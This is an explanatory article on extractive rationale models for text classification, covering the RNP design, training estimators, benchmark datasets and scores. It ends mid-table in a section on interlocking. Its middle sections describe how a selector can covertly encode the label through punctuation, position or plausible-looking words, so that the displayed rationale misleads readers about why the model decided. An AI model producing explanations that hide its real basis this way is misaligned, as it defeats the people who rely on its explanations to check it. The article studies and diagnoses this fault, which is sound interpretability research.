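# Extractive rationale models and the cooperative rationalization problem

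## How a model learns to select the text it predicts from

An extractive rationale model is a text classifier that predicts from a small part of the text and shows that part to the reader as its evidence. It has two neural networks. The selector takes in the whole text and chooses which words to keep as the rationale. The predictor receives only the rationale and predicts the label from it. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) with fields such as medicine in mind, where someone has to be able to check the basis of a decision. Later papers call it RNP, after the title. Many of them also call the selector a "generator", and the 2016 paper calls the predictor an "encoder".

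The selector and the predictor train together to make correct predictions, so researchers call this cooperative rationalization. But because they cooperate, the selector can learn to signal the label through its choice of words, and then the rationale doesn't explain the prediction.

### The mask and the objective

Lei and colleagues illustrate the design with a beer review whose writer gave five stars for look and four for smell. The writer first calls the beer delicious, then describes "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color with a relatively brilliant finish", and finally discusses the aroma. For predicting the look rating, the phrase about color would be a good rationale and the sentence about aroma would be a bad one.

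The model represents each word as a vector of numbers, so that the review is a sequence $X = [x_1, \dots, x_l]$. The selector produces a mask $M$, a string of zeros and ones with one entry per word, and the rationale $Z$ is the product of the two:

$$Z = M \odot X = [m_1x_1, \dots, m_lx_l], \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

Multiplying a word's vector by 1 leaves it unchanged, while multiplying it by 0 turns it into a row of zeros, which contains no information about the word. For the rationale above, the mask has ones at the six words from "a" to "color" and zeros everywhere else.

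The selector outputs a probability for each word, and the mask is sampled from those probabilities. In the simpler of the two 2016 versions, each word is sampled independently. The other version uses a recurrent network to condition each choice on the previous ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

Training adjusts the selector's parameters $\theta_s$ and the predictor's parameters $\theta_p$ together, to minimise one quantity:

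$$\min_{\theta_s,\,\theta_p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p(Y \mid M \odot X) + \Omega(M)\big].$$

The average runs over the training reviews and over the masks that the selector draws for them. The first term is the cross-entropy loss. It is zero when the predictor gives the true label $Y$ a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. (Lei and colleagues predicted the star rating as a number and used the squared error instead. Most later work turns the ratings into two classes and uses cross-entropy.)

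The second term, $\Omega$, keeps the rationale readable. Without it the selector could simply keep the whole review, and the model would be an ordinary classifier. The 2016 version is

$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

The first part penalises every selected word, and the second penalises every switch between selected and unselected text. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$. The six-word colour phrase then has a penalty of $10\lambda_1$, made up of $6\lambda_1$ for its length and $4\lambda_1$ for its two edges. Selecting only "pleasant", "red-amber" and "brilliant" gives a larger penalty, $15\lambda_1$, with half as many words, because three isolated words have six edges. Recent papers mostly replace the per-word penalty with a penalty for missing a target. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), for instance,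 penalises the distance between the share of words selected (the sparsity) and a preset level such as 10%.

The training objective doesn't mark the colour phrase, or any other text, as the correct rationale. Training uses only the review, the rating and the two penalties, so the selector can learn what counts as evidence only from what helps the predictor. The method is attractive because it doesn't require people to highlight text by hand, which is expensive.

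### What the objective is supposed to find

The 2016 paper justifies its objective by sufficiency: the rationale should predict the label about as well as the full text does. Later papers restate this in terms of mutual information, which, in the definition that Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, give, measures how far knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The best rationale is then the short selection with the highest mutual information with the label:

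$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before reading any of the text, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known. $H(Y)$ depends only on the data, and is one bit when half the reviews are positive. Raising the mutual information therefore means lowering $H(Y \mid Z)$.

Nobody can compute $H(Y \mid Z)$ directly for text, and this is where the cross-entropy comes in. For any predictor,

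$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(Y \mid Z) + D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,\hat P(Y \mid Z)\big).$$

The last term measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree, so the lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach on a given kind of rationale is $H(Y \mid Z)$. Training the predictor brings the cross-entropy closer to this minimum, and training the selector is meant to lower the minimum itself.

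Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* that the best possible solution of the joint objective also maximises the mutual information, provided both networks have enough capacity. Training is not guaranteed to reach that solution, because the selector gets its feedback from a predictor that is itself only partly trained.

Even with perfect training, the criterion can also select the wrong text. Drinkers who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste, so a sentence about taste can predict the smell rating. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with three pieces of text: one that causes the label, one that the label causes, and one with no direct link to it. Each predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. All three have the same mutual information with the label, about 0.53 bits,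 so the criterion does not favor the true cause.

A second limit is that training pushes the selector only weakly towards the full rationale. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a food review in which the writer says the food is delicious and that they like it very much. Either clause is enough to predict the label, so once the selector has one, adding the other barely lowers the loss.

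The predictor receives zeros in place of every unselected word, so those words cannot enter its calculation. Attention, the older way of showing which words matter, gives each word a weight, and a word with a low weight can still shift the result. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call the stronger guarantee "certification of exclusion" and consider it the main advantage of selecting words outright. The guarantee covers only the predictor, because the selector receives the whole review and an unselected word can still affect which other words the selector keeps.

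### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work through a mask whose values are drawn as 0 or 1. If the selector raises the probability of keeping "pleasant" from 0.70 to 0.71, the draw nearly always gives the same value as before, so the loss has no gradient that the selector can learn from.

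The *average* loss over all masks changes smoothly with the probabilities, but it is infeasible to compute exactly because a text of $l$ words has $2^l$ possible masks. The average beer review has 145 words, which gives roughly $4 \times 10^{43}$ masks.

Lei and colleagues used a policy gradient, specifically the REINFORCE method from reinforcement learning. It rests on a short identity. The average cost is the sum, over masks, of each mask's cost times its probability $p(M \mid X)$. Only the probability depends on the selector's parameters, and the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. Hence

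$$\nabla_{\theta_s}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(M)\,\nabla_{\theta_s} \log p(M \mid X)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The program draws some masks for the beer review, runs the predictor on each, and computes the losses. It then adjusts the selector so that masks with higher loss become less likely relative to those with lower loss. It updates the predictor with ordinary gradients from the same samples.

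The estimate is unbiased but noisy because each mask gets a single score. If a mask contains both "pleasant" and a stray comma, the comma gets credit too. Lei and colleagues suggested reducing the variance to steady training.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) presents the Gumbel-softmax estimator, which makes the choice itself smooth. It starts from an exact sampling method that adds a separate random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to the logarithm of each option's probability, then picks the option with the highest total. All the randomness is then in the added numbers, outside the network, but picking the highest total is still not a smooth step. The estimator replaces that step with a softmax, a smooth function that turns the totals into weights summing to one. A temperature setting $\tau$ controls how concentrated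 the weights are on the highest totals.

Suppose "pleasant" again has a 0.7 probability of being kept, and the random numbers are 0.2 for keeping and 0.5 for dropping. The totals are −0.16 and −0.70, so an exact draw would keep the word. The softmax gives keeping a weight of 0.63 at temperature 1 and 0.996 at temperature 0.1. These weights change smoothly with the selector's output, so gradients can pass through them.

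A soft weight such as 0.63 neither selects a word nor excludes it. At low temperatures the weights come close to 0 and 1 but never reach them. A common solution is the straight-through technique, in which the model computes its prediction with the hard choice and uses the gradient of the soft one. Chang and colleagues use this technique for a selector that picks one continuous block of text. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, trained RNP with the Gumbel method because it converged quickly and stably, and the method has since become the usual choice.

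Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, take a third approach. They draw each mask entry from a smooth distribution stretched slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then clip values outside that range to 0 or 1. Many entries are therefore exactly 0 or 1, and gradients still flow through the rest. The average value of the length penalty has an exact formula under this distribution, so they can target a chosen sparsity directly.

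### The reviews and the scores

Most results in this field come from a few review collections. The main one is BeerAdvocate, with about 1.5 million reviews that rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall quality. Julian McAuley, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky labelled every sentence in 994 of the reviews with the aspect it describes. Researchers treat those labelled sentences as the correct answer when they score a rationale.

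Ratings for different aspects have an average correlation of 63.5%, which could cause the confusion that Chang and colleagues describe. To reduce this correlation, Lei and colleagues predicted each aspect's rating from the other four and trained on the reviews with the largest prediction errors, about 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect. They dropped taste because it remained too strongly correlated with the overall score. Later papers usually label ratings of at most 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as negative and those of at least 0.6 as positive, and discard the rest.

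The hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor and cover location, service and cleanliness. For each aspect, Bao and colleagues had five students highlight 200 reviews, half positive and half negative, and asked them to mark short, coherent passages that were enough to support the label. Movie reviews are a third source. Chang and colleagues, for example, use the 25,000 reviews in the IMDB collection. The beer and hotel figures below come from Liu, Niu and colleagues and describe the versions in current use.

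| Task | Training reviews | Annotated reviews (positive / negative) | Share of text marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 33,782 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer aroma | 30,338 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer palate | 27,304 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel location | 14,472 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel service | 101,484 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel cleanliness | 150,098 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

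Only 13 of the 936 beer reviews annotated for appearance are negative, so a rationale score on beer reviews effectively measures performance on positive ones.

Papers report accuracy (the share of labels the predictor gets right), sparsity, and three measures of overlap with the human annotation. Precision is the share of selected words that people also marked. Recall is the share of marked words that the selector also selected. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

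These overlap scores depend heavily on how much text the selector keeps. A selector that keeps 10% of a review can recover at most 54% of a human annotation covering 18.5%, so its F1 cannot exceed about 70 out of 100 even if every word it picks is right. On beer palate, a selector that keeps 30% of the text cannot exceed about 41% precision. Comparing two methods means little unless they select about the same amount of text. None of these scores directly measures whether the selector is signalling the label.

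### The 2016 result and its later replications

Lei and colleagues trained separate models for appearance, smell and palate, and compared them with two baselines. One was a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, which selected the single words and word pairs with the highest weights. The other was a neural network with attention. They tuned all the methods to select similar amounts of text, 13–14% for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects, and chose the best training epoch without using the annotations. Bastings and colleagues later repeated the experiment and added their own method.

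| Precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| RNP, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| RNP, recurrent choices | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| RNP, as rebuilt by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| Clipped smooth distribution (Bastings and colleagues) | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

When the model predicted all the aspects together, its error was close to that of the best full-text network, even though it kept only a few words and had never received an example of a rationale.

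The test is also easier than it looks, because the annotation marks whole sentences and any word inside the right sentence counts as correct, whether it is "pleasant" or "with". A precision of 96.3% means that the selector reliably found the sentence about appearance, but it doesn't show whether the selected words express an opinion.

In a second experiment, the task was to find earlier questions on the AskUbuntu help forum that were similar to a new one. Lei and colleagues scored the ranking by mean average precision, which rewards placing the similar questions near the top. Ranking by the full body of the question scored 53.0 on the test set, and ranking by its title scored 60.0. Rationales containing 11.6% of the text scored 54.6, and those containing 32.8% scored 55.6. The selector therefore removed some noise from the question body, but its rationales ranked questions less well than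 the human-written titles did.

The beer result weakened when researchers moved from ratings to two classes. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt RNP for the appearance aspect and had it select 10% of the text. Its precision was 90.1% on the original rating task and 86.1% with positive and negative labels. With those labels, its accuracy was 82.05%, compared with 87.59% for a classifier given the full text. They attribute the weaker result to ratings giving the selector finer feedback than yes-or-no labels. Their baseline of randomly chosen words had a precision of 17.75%, close to the share of the text that was annotated.

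Liu, Niu and colleagues report even lower figures for RNP in a recent setup with different networks. On appearance, at about 10% sparsity, its precision was 69.3%, its recall 37.6% and its F1 48.8. On hotel service, RNP predicted 97.5% of the labels correctly, but only 34.2% of the words it selected were ones that people had highlighted.

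## How a selection can pass the label to the predictor

A selector can signal the label without selecting any evidence for it. Yu, Chang and colleagues describe the simplest case in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. The full text always determines the label, and the selector has learned to predict it. The selector keeps only the first word of every text whose label is 0, and only the last word of every text whose label is 1. The predictor is always right if it answers 0 when the remaining word is at the start and 1 when it is at the end, regardless of what the word is.

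The rule works because masking leaves the remaining word in its original position. The rationale is sufficient, and because one word has at most two edges, its 2016 penalty is at most $5\lambda_1$, half the penalty for the six-word colour phrase. But a reader who sees only the word "the" learns nothing about why the model gave its answer.

Yu, Chang and colleagues call it degeneration when the rationale encodes the label in trivial information, such as punctuation or position, without explaining it. They argue that any purely cooperative model can in theory degenerate if its selector can predict the label accurately.

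Giving the predictor a list of the selected words, with no gaps, would hide their positions, but the selector could still signal the label through which words it picks.

### A worked example with punctuation

Suppose a collection of reviews is half positive and half negative. Every review contains a full stop, a comma and one sentiment word, which is "lovely" in the positive reviews and "awful" in the negative ones. The selector may keep one item from each review.

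If the selection includes the sentiment word, the predictor can learn to give the true label a probability of 1. The cross-entropy is then $-\ln 1 = 0$.

Now suppose the selector keeps the full stop in positive reviews and the comma in negative ones. It still uses the sentiment word to decide which mark to keep, but the predictor never receives that word. The predictor learns that a full stop means positive and a comma means negative, and the cross-entropy is again 0. Both selectors keep one item per review, so the length penalty is also the same for both.

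The difference appears only in a comparison with the reviews themselves:

| Selected item | Probability of a positive label, given that the selector chose it | Probability of a positive label, given that the review contains it |
|---|---|---|
| "lovely" | 1 | 1 |
| "awful" | 0 | 0 |
| full stop | 1 | 0.5 |
| comma | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who knew only that a review contains a full stop could do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ nats, or one bit. The whole drop from 0.693 to 0 comes from the selector's choice of punctuation mark.

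In this example, the sentiment word and the punctuation score equally well under the objective. With messier text, the punctuation can score better. Suppose the full review determines the label, but only through several weak clues, and the best single word agrees with the label 90% of the time. Selecting that word leaves a loss of 0.325 nats, while the punctuation code still reduces the loss to 0.

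A code can also be partial. If the selector keeps the full stop in 70% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, and the comma otherwise, the predictor can lower its loss from 0.693 to 0.611. Liu, Niu and colleagues describe this case in general terms. They call a pattern trivial if it is independent of the label in the original data. Once a selector $g$ decides where the pattern appears in the rationales, the independence can fail:

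$$P(Y=1 \mid Z=t_+,\, g) > P(Y=1),$$

where $t_+$ is a trivial pattern that the selector picks more often from positive texts. The predictor trains only on pairs of rationales and labels that the selector has produced, so it learns the left-hand side. A dataset with no misleading correlations of its own can therefore still give rise to one.

Liu, Niu and colleagues also print an example from a trained RNP model. The review describes the beer as murky, with a low head, and its appearance label is positive. The model selects a single full stop as its rationale and still predicts the label correctly. They say they cherry-picked the example, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often.

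### How much a mask can carry

A mask that keeps exactly 10 words out of 100 can take $\binom{100}{10} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$ different forms. If the predictor responded differently to each of them, the mask alone could carry $\log_2(1.7 \times 10^{13}) \approx 44$ bits, far more than the one bit needed for a binary label.

Stricter limits on the rationale do little to prevent this. If the 10 words have to form one continuous block, the block can start in 91 places, so the choice of position can still carry about 6.5 bits. Choosing a single word out of 100 can carry about 6.6 bits. A binary label needs only one bit, so any selector with at least two permitted masks has enough capacity to pass it. The only selector with no capacity is one that keeps the same positions in every text.

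The spare capacity also lets a selector include a code in a rationale that looks good. A selector allowed ten words could take nine from the sentence about appearance and use the tenth to signal the label. It could even signal the label within that same sentence, for instance by including or leaving out a comma. Precision would still be 100%, because the beer annotation marks whole sentences.

The capacity of the mask is an upper limit. The selector computes the mask from the text, so the rationale cannot contain more information about the label than the text does:

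$$H(Y \mid Z) \geq H(Y \mid X).$$

A perfect code therefore makes the predictor as accurate as a classifier given the full text. A rationale containing all the relevant evidence would do the same, so high accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

### The general definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the comparison in the table above into a definition. Let $m$ be a mask and let $a$ be the words at the positions that it keeps. The selector encodes if, for some rationales that it actually produces,

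$$P(Y \mid X_m = a,\ M = m) \neq P(Y \mid X_m = a).$$

The right-hand side covers every text with the words $a$ in those positions, while the left-hand side covers only the texts where the selector chose exactly those words. If the two probabilities are equal, the predictive information in the rationale lies in the words themselves, a property that Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get".

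They prove that encoding requires two conditions to hold together. First, some texts must contain the selected words in the same positions but receive a different mask. Second, among the texts that contain those words, the label's distribution must depend on whether the selector chose them.

The punctuation code meets both conditions. Every review contains a full stop, but the selector keeps it only in the positive half. A selector that keeps "lovely" whenever it appears fails the first condition. A selector that chooses between the full stop and the comma according to whether the review has an odd or even number of words meets the first condition. If the number of words is unrelated to the label, it fails the second, so its rationales are useless but don't encode the label.

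The definition applies to any kind of input. In one of the paper's examples, a model distinguishes pneumonia from a common cold. The selector shows the patient's height when the symptoms and test results together point to pneumonia, and hair colour otherwise. Neither feature is relevant to the diagnosis, but a predictor that receives only the selected feature is as accurate as one that receives the whole record.

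*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines label leakage by the same comparison of probabilities. It adds a second fault, feature leakage, in which the selection reveals the values of features it leaves out. Its example has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to the sum of the two.

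| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first feature = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second feature = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second feature = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The label is the sum of the two features, so the value of one feature isn't enough to determine it. If the first feature is 1, for example, the label is equally likely to be 1 or 2. But each display in the third column appears in only one row, so the predictor can always recover the label and both features, even though the displays include only three of the table's eight feature values.

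Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. If every combination of feature values can occur and the selector must keep exactly one feature, this condition means that its choice cannot depend on the input.

Puli and colleagues give a more permissive definition. Suppose that, in food reviews like the earlier one, a selector keeps "delicious" whenever the word appears and otherwise keeps the clause about liking the food. Selecting that clause reveals that "delicious" is absent, so the selector leaks a feature. But if either clause is enough to determine the label, the absence adds no information about the label, and under their definition the selector doesn't encode. Oosterhuis and colleagues defend the stricter rule by arguing that features usually correlate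 with the label, so a selection that leaks features will tend to leak the label too.

### Codes made of plausible words

The numbers in the punctuation example stay the same if "nice" replaces the full stop and "poor" replaces the comma, provided every review contains both words. The selector works out the label from the rest of the review and keeps "nice" when the label is positive and "poor" when it is negative, so the predictor is always right. A reader would probably find these rationales convincing, but a change to another sentence in the review could have made the selector keep "poor" instead of "nice".

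In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the term "dominant selector" for a selector that reaches a decision from one span of text, then passes on a different span that will lead the predictor to the same decision. In their example, a product review contains both praise and complaints. A selector that has already decided that the review is positive passes on the word "nice", which supports that decision, although the selector made it for other reasons.

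In an example from Puli and colleagues, the selected word doesn't describe the movie being reviewed. Some reviews begin by describing the writer's day as terrible and then give a verdict on the movie. Others begin with the movie and end with the day. "Terrible" signals a bad review more reliably than "not great". A selector can therefore use "not great", said of the movie, to predict a negative label, and then select "terrible" from the remark about the day. The predictor becomes more confident, and the reader sees a strongly negative word unrelated to the movie.

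Looking for odd selections such as punctuation will therefore find only some encodings. Whether a rationale encodes the label depends on what the selector picks in other texts that contain the same words, so you can't tell from a single rationale.

### Observed cases

Yu, Chang and colleagues looked for degeneration in RNP itself. They used only the parts of beer reviews that follow a heading such as "appearance:", so every sentence was about the right aspect and the selector had to find the informative words within it. They penalised rationales with more than three separate pieces or more than 20% of the words. RNP reached 76.4% accuracy on the development set, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text.

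RNP tended to select colours. In one positive review, the reviewer praised a huge tan head and thick lacing (the foam left on the glass), but RNP selected "dark-brown/black color". From a negative review in which the reviewer compared the beer to swamp water, it selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. Yu, Chang and colleagues point out that most descriptions of appearance start with the colour, so a selector can divide the colour words into two groups and use one group for each label. They take the lower accuracy as a sign that such a code fitted the training reviews but worked poorly on new ones.

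This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Colour may be weak but real evidence of how a drinker rates a beer's appearance, and selecting weak evidence would also lower accuracy. A direct test would compare the reviews in which the model selected "yellow" with all the reviews that contain "yellow" in the same place, but the experiment didn't make this comparison. The strongest sign of a fault is that the model left out "pretty gross", which appeared in the negative review. A version of the model with a complement predictor selected that phrase and reached 80.4% accuracy.

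The clearest case comes from images. L2X, the method from *Learning to Explain*, also trains a selector and a predictor together, and the user sets how many features to keep. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and allowed it one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels.

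One pixel contains very little information about which digit someone wrote, and Puli and colleagues note that the pixel L2X selected was a black one from the background. The pixel's position identified the digit. The 784 possible positions are more than enough to encode ten digits. Jethani and colleagues gave the same selections to a separate classifier, EVAL-X, which had learned from randomly chosen pixels and so could not have learned this code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing.

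A similar gap appeared on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and about half the images showed one. L2X kept ten small squares of each image and was right 75.0% of the time, close to the 78.0% for the full image. The separate classifier was right 54.0% of the time on the same squares.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested for leakage without using a second classifier. They built a task with ten binary features and computed the highest accuracy a selector could reach without leakage at each level of sparsity. Four existing methods exceeded that limit, including REAL-X, which was designed to prevent encoding. TabNet, one of the four, predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the formula for the label involves all ten. The label has six possible values and there are 45 ways to choose two features out of ten, so the choice of pair alone can identify the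 label.

High accuracy on meaningless selections may also come from memorisation rather than encoding. Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a selector to keep 10% of each beer review with no reward for predicting the label, then trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the aroma training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment that it could use. Liu, Niu and colleagues conclude that their predictor had learned trivial patterns. But its accuracy didn't carry over to the validation reviews, which suggests that it had memorised training examples. A code that the selector applies consistently would also work on new texts. Memorisation can't explain the L2X result on digits, which comes from test images.

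### What the objective rewards

Jethani and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, encoding is the best solution to the objective. Their results cover models that train a selector and a predictor together, with a penalty on the number of selected features. RNP with independent choices is one of these models.

The first lemma concerns classification without noise, where the input fully determines the label. It assumes that there are at least as many features as classes and that the penalty rises with each feature selected. It also assumes that the predictor can distinguish missing features from selected ones, and that both networks are flexible enough to learn any rule they need. Under these conditions, the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

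The proof counts masks. With $D$ features, the number of masks that keep at most $n$ of them is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{D}{i}.$$

For $n=1$ there are $D+1$ possible masks, so each of the $K$ classes can have its own mask if $K \leq D$. The selector predicts the class and outputs the mask assigned to it, and the predictor reads the class from the mask. The prediction loss is then as low as possible, so any solution that selects more features does worse because of the penalty. An average beer review has 145 words, which gives 146 possible masks when only two are needed for two classes.

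The single feature selected in the lemma may be meaningful. If a word such as "awful" settles the label, selecting it also satisfies the lemma. But a code can use even fewer words. With balanced classes, the selector can keep nothing for positive texts and one word for negative texts, which averages half a word per text. A selector that doesn't encode the label needs at least one word in every text to get every label right, because an empty rationale would leave the label at 50/50. Jethani and colleagues saw something like this code in practice when a comparison model they trained on the digits signalled 1 and 7 by selecting a few pixels or none.

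The lemma doesn't apply to models with a sparsity target, because their penalty doesn't rise with every selected word and an empty rationale would incur a large penalty. The target still allows the 44-bit codes described above, and no term in the objective penalizes them.

A companion result drops the assumption that the label is noise-free. The selector may then need to pass on a probability, such as an 83% chance that a review is positive. Jethani and colleagues show that a code exists whenever there are at least as many masks as probabilities to distinguish. For a 145-word review, masks that select at most one word are enough to give the probability to the nearest percent, and masks that select at most two words can distinguish 10,586 levels. The result shows that such a code is possible, but not that it is the best solution.

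The other lemma concerns what Jethani and colleagues call control flow features, which matter only because they determine which other features matter. Their example is a patient with chest pain and a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The lemma assumes that the label follows such a branching process, that each branch ends in a different set of features, and that the penalty again rises with every selected feature. The best solution then leaves out the control flow features.

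The predictor does equally well whether the selector shows troponin and the relevant scan or only the scan, because the type of scan already identifies which branch applied. Showing only the scan has a lower penalty. This only works if each branch has a different set of features. If both branches ended in the same scan, the predictor couldn't tell them apart without troponin.

Dropping the control flow feature is a form of encoding, as an example from Puli and colleagues shows. Three features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent coin flips, and $c$ is the control flow feature. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 when $c=1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 when $c=0$. The selector shows $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$, and never shows $c$. If it shows $a=1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Among all inputs with $a=1$, the probability is only 0.7, because for half of them the label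 depends on $b$ instead. The selected feature is real evidence, unlike the background pixel, but the reader doesn't learn why it was the relevant one.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which the sign of an eleventh feature decides which formula produces the label. Although that feature matters for every example, the lemma predicts that the selector will never choose it. L2X chose it in 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of cases on the three datasets. INVASE, a similar method that penalizes each selected feature, chose it in 41.1%, 47.2% and 37.6%. Jethani and colleagues attribute the INVASE figures to training that did not reach the best solution. L2X has a fixed quota of features and no penalty for selecting features within it, so when the quota is large enough, leaving out the eleventh feature does not improve its objective.

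## Why joint training settles on poor selections

The lemmas of Jethani and colleagues describe the best solution to the joint objective. Training can also stop at a worse solution, and misleading correlations in the data can make a poor selection optimal even when the selector encodes nothing. Papers often treat these faults as one, partly because the resulting rationales can look the same.

A model that predicts a beer's aroma rating might select the opening sentence of a review, which is about colour, for any of three reasons. The selector may be encoding the label by predicting the rating from the rest of the review, then keeping the opening sentence for positive reviews and the closing one for negative reviews. The data may contain a shortcut, with beers that look attractive in this collection also tending to smell good. Or the selector and predictor may be interlocked. In that case,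 the sentence about colour is weaker evidence than the sentence about aroma, but the predictor has trained only on opening sentences and makes large errors on anything else, so the selector keeps choosing them.

| Fault | Does the selected text predict the label without the selector's help? | Would perfect training remove the fault? | Would cleaner data remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | No, or less well | No | No |
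| Interlocking | Yes, but other text predicts it better | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Data shortcut | Yes | Only if the real evidence predicts better | Yes |

### Shortcuts already in the data

The standard response to data shortcuts is the invariant rationalization method of Chang and colleagues, which requires a record of the environment each training text came from. An environment is a part of the data with its own mix of texts, such as the reviews of one brand of beer. The method assumes that the true cause of a label predicts the label equally well in every environment.

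Their toy example shows that environments help because only the causal text keeps the same relationship with the label across them. In the first environment, three pieces of text each predict the label correctly 90% of the time. The second environment changes only one number: the causal text is positive in 60% of cases instead of 50%. The causal text still predicts the label with 90% accuracy. The text that the label causes is now right 92.6% of the time when it is positive and 86.7% when it is negative. For the text with no direct link to the label, the figures are 91.2% and 88.3%.

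The new criterion therefore maximises the mutual information under an extra condition,

$$H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z),$$

where $E$ is the environment. Once the rationale is known, the environment must add no information about the label. To enforce this, Chang and colleagues train two predictors on the same rationale and give only one of them the environment as an input. The selector minimises

$$L_i + \lambda\, h(L_i - L_e),$$

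where $L_i$ is the loss of the predictor without the environment, $L_e$ is the loss of the predictor with it, and $h$ is an increasing function. The selector pays a penalty whenever knowing the environment improves the prediction.

The penalty is weak if the environments are too similar. In the toy example, with equal amounts of data from each environment, knowing the environment lowers the loss on the label-caused text by only about 0.001 nats out of 0.324. A difference that small would hardly affect the selector without a very large $\lambda$.

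Chang and colleagues' experiment on movie reviews used environments that differ more. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of each sentence, and the choice of mark agreed with the review's label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other. Knowing which half a review came from, as well as its punctuation mark, reduces uncertainty about the label by about 0.032 nats. In the test reviews, the agreement fell to 10% and 30%, so a model that relied on the punctuation would usually be wrong. RNP selected the added punctuation in 78.24% of test reviews and was 72.25% accurate. The invariant model never selected it and was 87.05% accurate.

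Chang and colleagues left the complement-predictor model of Yu, Chang and colleagues out of this test because it would have to select all the punctuation. The model penalises leaving predictive text outside the rationale, which can remedy one of the three faults but make another worse.

For beer reviews, the training environments were based on the correlation between ratings. A linear model predicted each aspect's rating from the others, and the reviews it predicted most easily became the training data, split into two environments of 5,000 reviews. The usual procedure discards such reviews. When each model had to select a block of 30 words for appearance, RNP reached 81.65% accuracy on the validation set and the invariant model 82.85%, but their rationale F1 scores were 29.3 and 60.7. With 20 words, the invariant model also had higher F1 scores on aroma (42.6 against 34.3) and palate (48.0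 against 21.6).

*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same three networks to toxic-language classifiers. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) extends the idea to graphs, where a shape that determines the label may appear mostly with one kind of background in training and another in testing.

Requiring invariance still allows the selector to encode the label in its choice of tokens. If it does so perfectly using full stops and commas, the predictor is right in every environment, so both losses are zero and there is no gap between them to penalise.

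### A game with two sentences

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* explains interlocking with a two-sentence text in which sentence 1 is more informative. The selector keeps one of the sentences, and the predictor can specialise in either. Yu, Zhang and colleagues give each combination an illustrative payoff, the negative of the loss, which is the same for both networks.

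| | Predictor fits sentence 1 | Predictor fits sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

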